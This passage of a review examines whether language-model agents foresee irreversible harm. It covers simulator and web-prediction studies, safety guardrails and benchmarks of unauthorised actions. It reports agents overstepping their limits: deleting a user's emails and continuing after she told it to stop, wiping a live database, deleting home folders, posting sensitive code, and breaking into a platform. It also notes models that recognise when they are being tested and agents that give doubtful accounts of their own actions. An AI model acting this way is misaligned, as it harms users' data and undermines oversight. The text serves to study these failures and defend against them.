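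The test may understate what these models can recognise, since each image showed a single moment and a slightly displaced object can look normal to anyone who doesn't know where it started. The eleven models also didn't include the newest ones, such as GPT-6-Astra. Still, the errors matter for any system that uses an unadapted language model to judge predicted outcomes. If the best of these models judged a world model's predictions no more accurately than it judged these images, it would approve more than four in ten of the harmful plans, even with perfect predictions.

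## Tests and incidents with language-model agents

A language-model agent usually works on a computer. It takes in text or screenshots, then runs commands, edits files, clicks buttons and sends messages. Its irreversible side effects include deleted files, mistaken payments and emails to the wrong person. It doesn't need a separate world model, because the language model was trained on many descriptions of what commands do and can write a prediction before acting. The training text also includes many accounts of people losing data, so the agent starts with more information about harm than most of the robots did.

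The comparison with a falling tower is partly apt. Suppose someone asks an agent to free up disk space, and the largest folder contains the only copy of the family's photos. Deleting that folder, like pulling the book out sideways, is the quickest way to do the task, but it would destroy something the person didn't mention. To spare the photos, the agent has to predict that deleting the folder would erase them, recognise that the loss would be permanent and unwanted, and delete something else.

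A person can see that a stack of blocks is leaning, but a folder shows no visible sign that deleting it is risky. The effect of a deletion command is exact and documented, so the uncertainty is mostly about hidden facts, such as which folder a name refers to or whether a backup exists. The risk of a fall changes gradually with a block's position, whereas one wrong word in a command can turn a harmless deletion into a total loss. Noisy prediction therefore doesn't naturally give an agent a safety margin.

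Reversibility also works differently on computers than in the physical world. Engineers can restore deleted files from a backup, but no one can take back an email that someone has already read. Engineers can also often copy a whole computer system and try an action on the copy first, which isn't possible with a physical object such as a shelf.

### An exact simulator that helped few models

In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Cheng Qian and colleagues tested whether agents benefit from such a copy. They gave nine vision-language models four tasks, two of which include moves the agent can't undo. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid and fails if it steps into a hole. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes to marked squares and can get one permanently stuck against a wall. The other two tasks were finding a location from first-person images and moving objects with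 a robot arm.

At each step, the agent could take an action for real or try it in a simulator. The simulator was an exact copy of the task, so its predictions were always right. The table gives success rates without and with access to the simulator, and the share of runs in which the agent used it at least once.

| Model | FrozenLake | Sokoban | Average of four tasks | Runs using the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
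| GPT-5 | 77% → 89% | 6% → 14% | 47% → 48% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 86% → 89% | 3% → 0% | 41% → 43% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 58% → 58% | 2% → 2% | 40% → 36% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% → 39% | 0% → 0% | 27% → 22% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 70% → 66% | 0% → 3% | 35% → 27% | 99.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 59% → 55% | 2% → 3% | 42% → 38% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 61% → 45% | 0% → 0% | 37% → 33% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 59% → 58% | 0% → 2% | 40% → 34% | 53% |
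| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36% → 45% | 2% → 0% | 20% → 20% | 7% |

Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator, and bad predictions can't be the reason. GPT-5 was an exception and improved on both tasks with irreversible moves. The percentages are consistent with 64 runs of each game, so its gains would be about eight more successful runs of FrozenLake and five more of Sokoban. These gains are encouraging but could partly be luck.

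The two games also differ in how an agent can recognise an irreversible move. A fall into a hole shows up in the next simulated state, but a stuck Sokoban box looks like any other box beside a wall. Even an agent that predicts the next state exactly therefore has to work out that no later push can free the box. In both games the irreversible move also makes the agent fail its task, so neither game tests whether an agent would protect something its task doesn't require it to protect.

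Qian and colleagues traced many failures to how the agents used the simulator. Some agents kept replanning without making progress, and others used it to confirm a single guess instead of comparing alternatives. Agents misused about 15% of the predictions. They also tended to fail more in runs with many simulator calls, probably because a confused agent makes more calls. Forcing agents to simulate every action lowered average success on all four tasks.

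The study's most quoted figure, that some models used simulation in fewer than 1% of cases, comes from a separate test in which models answered questions about pictures and could consult a video generator. Five of the nine models consulted it that rarely. In the agent tasks, average use of simulation ranged from 7% to nearly 100%.

A further test removed the simulator and required the model to write its own prediction before each move. GPT-5's success rate on FrozenLake rose from 77% to 82%, a little under half of the improvement it showed with access to the simulator, when it reached 89%. Training a small Qwen model on 531 successful interactions raised its FrozenLake score only from 45% to 48%, and hardly improved its performance on other kinds of task.

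### Predicting a web page before clicking

Engineers can't copy most live websites, and actions such as placing an order can't simply be reversed. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, therefore used a language model to imagine each page's response. Their system, WebDreamer, repeats four steps:

1. A language model proposes several actions and discards irrelevant ones.
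2. For each remaining action, it describes in words how the page would change.
3. It scores each predicted result as 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if the agent would be on track and 0 if the action would be wrong, then averages several such scores.
4. The agent carries out the action with the best average and looks at the real page.

With GPT-4o, WebDreamer raised success from 26% to 37% on one set of live-website tasks and from 20.2% to 25% on another. Simulating one step ahead worked best. On test sites that the researchers could reset, an agent that explored with real clicks and then backtracked succeeded slightly more often (26.2% against WebDreamer's 23.6%) but took four to five times as long.

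This is model-based foresight, but the score measures only progress on the task. Suppose a user wants to know the total price of a lamp including delivery. The agent could click "Place order", which would show the total on a receipt, or open the delivery page. If the language model scores the order 1, 1 and 0.5, the average is 0.83, while the delivery page might average 0.5. The agent would then buy the lamp, even though it had correctly predicted the purchase. A good language model might well score the order as wrong, because people who ask for a price don't always want to buy. But the method doesn't require this, and Gu and colleagues measured only task success, so their results don't show how often the agent made unwanted purchases.

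Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) write in *SafePred* that similar systems such as WMA and WebEvolver also used predicted pages mainly to improve task performance. They built a guard against delayed damage by agents that operate a computer. In one case they observed, an agent was setting up a Python project. Changing the computer's own Python version gets the project running, but it can break other services that depend on the old version, and fixing this may require reinstalling the system.

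Before each action $a$, their guard asks a language model to predict the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task. The model then lists the written safety policies that the predicted outcome would violate, $V(a)$. A fixed formula $\phi$ turns the list into a risk score, and the agent may proceed only if

$$\phi\big(V(a)\big) \le \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold. Otherwise the guard explains the risk and the agent proposes something else. Chen and colleagues state plainly that "State prediction is not equivalent to risk prediction", which is why they supply the policies. In the terms used for the shelf, the designer still writes down what counts as harm, although in words and at a fairly general level.

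With GPT-4o as the agent, the guard raised compliance with the policies from 87% to 99% on 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark, and from 54.8% to 97.6% on WASP, which tests resistance to malicious instructions planted in web pages. Task success also rose. The evidence about delayed damage is much weaker, because only 44 of the 100 desktop tasks involved long-term risks and, going by the percentages, the unguarded agent broke a policy in just three of them. The guarded agent broke none, but neither did an agent with a generic safety prompt, which completed only one of the 44 tasks.

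### Whether the predictions make the difference

Newer models gave less consistent results. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had no predictions with agents that could request them and agents that had to pass a predictive check before acting. By default, the same language model served as both agent and world model. The table shows scores out of 100 on office-style digital tasks. The safety score measures whether agents kept to limits on tools, files and information.

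| Model | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: compulsory | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

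Compulsory checks improved the safety score of all four models here, but made them process about six times as much text. *DreamGuard* (2026) aims to avoid this extra processing by replacing the language model's look-ahead with a small network that keeps a running estimate of risk. In simulated household tasks, compulsory checks helped only Gemini, raising the share of tasks it completed with confirmed safety from 20.4% to 33.0%. The other three models did slightly or clearly worse.

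When predictions were optional, agents requested one in 25% to 47% of the digital runs and in at most 16% of the household runs. They usually changed their action afterwards, but the new action was seldom safer.

Zhao and colleagues then altered the content of the predictions to see whether it mattered. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks:

| What the check gave the agent | Safety | Completion |
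|---|---|---|
| No check | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| The model's real predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Predictions with their meaning reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results from running the action in a separate copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The agent scored higher on safety with nonsense than with real predictions. An agent that gets little done has fewer chances to break a rule, so much of the benefit may come from the interruption. The content of the real predictions did help the agent finish its work. In the last row, which bears more directly on foresight, trying each action in a separate copy gave accurate information about its immediate result, yet the safety score was no better than with the model's own predictions. Checking one action at a time could miss the violations that came later in the run.

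Several models also missed many more risky actions when they had to predict further ahead, even though their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable. This can happen when most actions are safe.

### Three deletions

Experiments can separate the three abilities by holding predictions fixed or by telling the agent the rule. Accidents in real use seldom allow this.

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email in February 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) recounts that she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. The agent had followed this routine for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and the instruction was apparently lost when the system compressed the conversation to fit the model's working memory. The agent began deleting emails and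 kept going after she messaged it from her phone to stop.

If that explanation is right, the agent predicted the deletions, since deletion was its goal, but failed to recognize that they were unwanted because it had lost the information that made them so. When Yue later asked whether it remembered her instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated it. This would suggest instead that it failed to act on information it still had, but the reply is poor evidence because her question had just reminded it of the rule.

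The PocketOS case looks more like a failure of prediction. Jer Crane, the company's founder, reported in April 2026 that a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had tried to fix a login problem in a test version of the company's software by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live customer database along with its backups. The agent afterwards wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test version and hadn't checked. Railway later recovered the data, so the loss was reversible, though it had looked permanent to both the agent and the owner.

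Even in this case, the agent's explanation doesn't establish whether it had detected that it was guessing. A language model asked to explain its behaviour can produce a plausible story from the record of its actions, whether or not that story describes what caused them. If the agent did detect its uncertainty, it failed to act on it.

In the third case, some users of OpenAI's coding agent Codex lost files from their home folders. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained that the model, running with full access to the computer, tried to reuse the variable `$HOME` for a temporary folder. That variable normally holds the location of the user's personal files. The model then mistakenly deleted `$HOME` itself. Presumably it failed to predict that the command would delete more than temporary files. If it had correctly predicted which folder the command would delete, it might have treated that folder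 as valuable.

Reports like these come from the owner, the vendor or the agent, each with only a partial view of what happened inside the model. They also don't show how often agents make such deletions, because nobody counts the similar tasks in which agents deleted nothing important.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Agents seem to exceed their authority about one time in five, according to a figure that has circulated since October 2026. It comes from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. The researchers collected 44 real cases in which an agent had done something its user hadn't authorised, and expanded them into 286 tasks. They ran each task with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and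 three software frameworks, or 6,864 runs in all.

The researchers listed unauthorised actions for each task and made sure the agent could finish without them. In one task, the user asked an agent to diagnose a programming error and allowed it to consult a forum. The agent found the fix, but also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. Agents took at least one listed action in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and set-up.

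The figure therefore measures how often agents overstep in situations chosen because they had led agents to overstep before, not how often agents overstep in ordinary use. It also doesn't directly measure irreversibility, since an unauthorised "like" on a web page counts as much as an unauthorised deletion.

Zhang and colleagues wrote 91 pairs of tasks in which the unauthorised action caused direct harm in one version but not the other. An agent that predicted the consequences and gave them weight should overstep less often in the harmful version. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of the harmful versions and 20.8% of the harmless ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the four models, only Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly more careful when the action was harmful. Overall, agents overstepped about as often at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). Agents that asked the user something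 before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't ask. The researchers did not assign agents to ask, however, so the tasks or the agents may have differed in other ways.

*DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) examines how company agents use their permissions. Agents looked something up before acting in more than 99% of runs, but in 32.8% of the runs where the action wasn't authorised, they did harm before they had enough evidence to decide. In runs where they gathered enough evidence first, the four strongest configurations decided correctly at least 97% of the time. Their main weakness seems to have been acting before they had enough evidence, which is similar to how the PocketOS agent described its own behaviour.

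Agents can also break rules they know. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that arrange medical care for patients. Agents that had read the instructions on consent still acted without the required permission in 29% of runs, compared with 39% for those that hadn't read them.

Results are better for routine work with clear rules. *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents* (2026) reports that two GPT-5.6 models never used a forbidden tool in 840 runs. The paper also gives the uncertainty for each group of 84 runs. If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of no violations in 84 independent runs is $(1-p)^{84}$, which falls to 5% at $p \approx 3.5\%$. Zero violations in one group is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.5%. Even a much lower rate matters when the loss is irreversible. An agent with a 1% chance of a destructive mistake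 per task has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 tasks.

### Training agents to avoid destructive actions

Developers have responded partly by training models to avoid destructive actions. OpenAI noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when a user had edited files while the model was working. In training GPT-5.3-Codex, it added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and it rewarded the model for not reverting them. The company also noted that a simple request such as "clean the folder" can lead to commands that permanently delete data.

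This is close to learned penalty avoidance, except that the model earns a reward for restraint. Constrained learners adjusted to a cost signal in a similar way. The training doesn't require the model to predict what the user would lose, although a language model may do so anyway. It also depends on someone noticing the problem first. *OpenAI mitigates Codex file deletion issue caused by GPT-5.6 models* reports that the company responded to the home-folder deletions with an instruction not to reuse system variables, stricter automatic checks on risky deletion commands, and further safety training. People had already lost files by then. Moving the trial and error into a learned model, as Yang proposes, would keep such mistakes away from live accounts.

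The home-folder case also illustrates a limit of avoidance training. A model trained never to delete a user's files can still delete them if it misidentifies them as temporary. Training like that of GPT-5.3-Codex would have taught GPT-5.6 to leave users' work alone, but not necessarily to track what a variable contained.

Newer models seem considerably more careful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data or make unauthorised transactions in realistic workplace tests. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. After its agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6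 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

These results show that the model behaves better, but not why. It might predict damage more accurately, give more weight to limits, or recognise situations like those in which training rewarded restraint. OpenAI warns that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models can detect that they are being tested. A more informative test would involve an unfamiliar risk of loss, such as a storage system whose delete command also removes the backups, and check whether the agent discovers the risk before running the command.

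Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes still takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. If that reading is right, the model acted despite this awareness, so better predictions alone would not have prevented the damage.

Deliberation may partly determine whether agents avoid destructive actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that strengthening patterns of internal activity associated with calm reduced the model's deliberation and led to more destructive behaviour. Strengthening patterns associated with frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that higher reasoning effort barely changed how often agents overstepped.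 Longer reasoning might help only when the model considers what could go wrong, since an agent can also use it to plan a harmful deletion.
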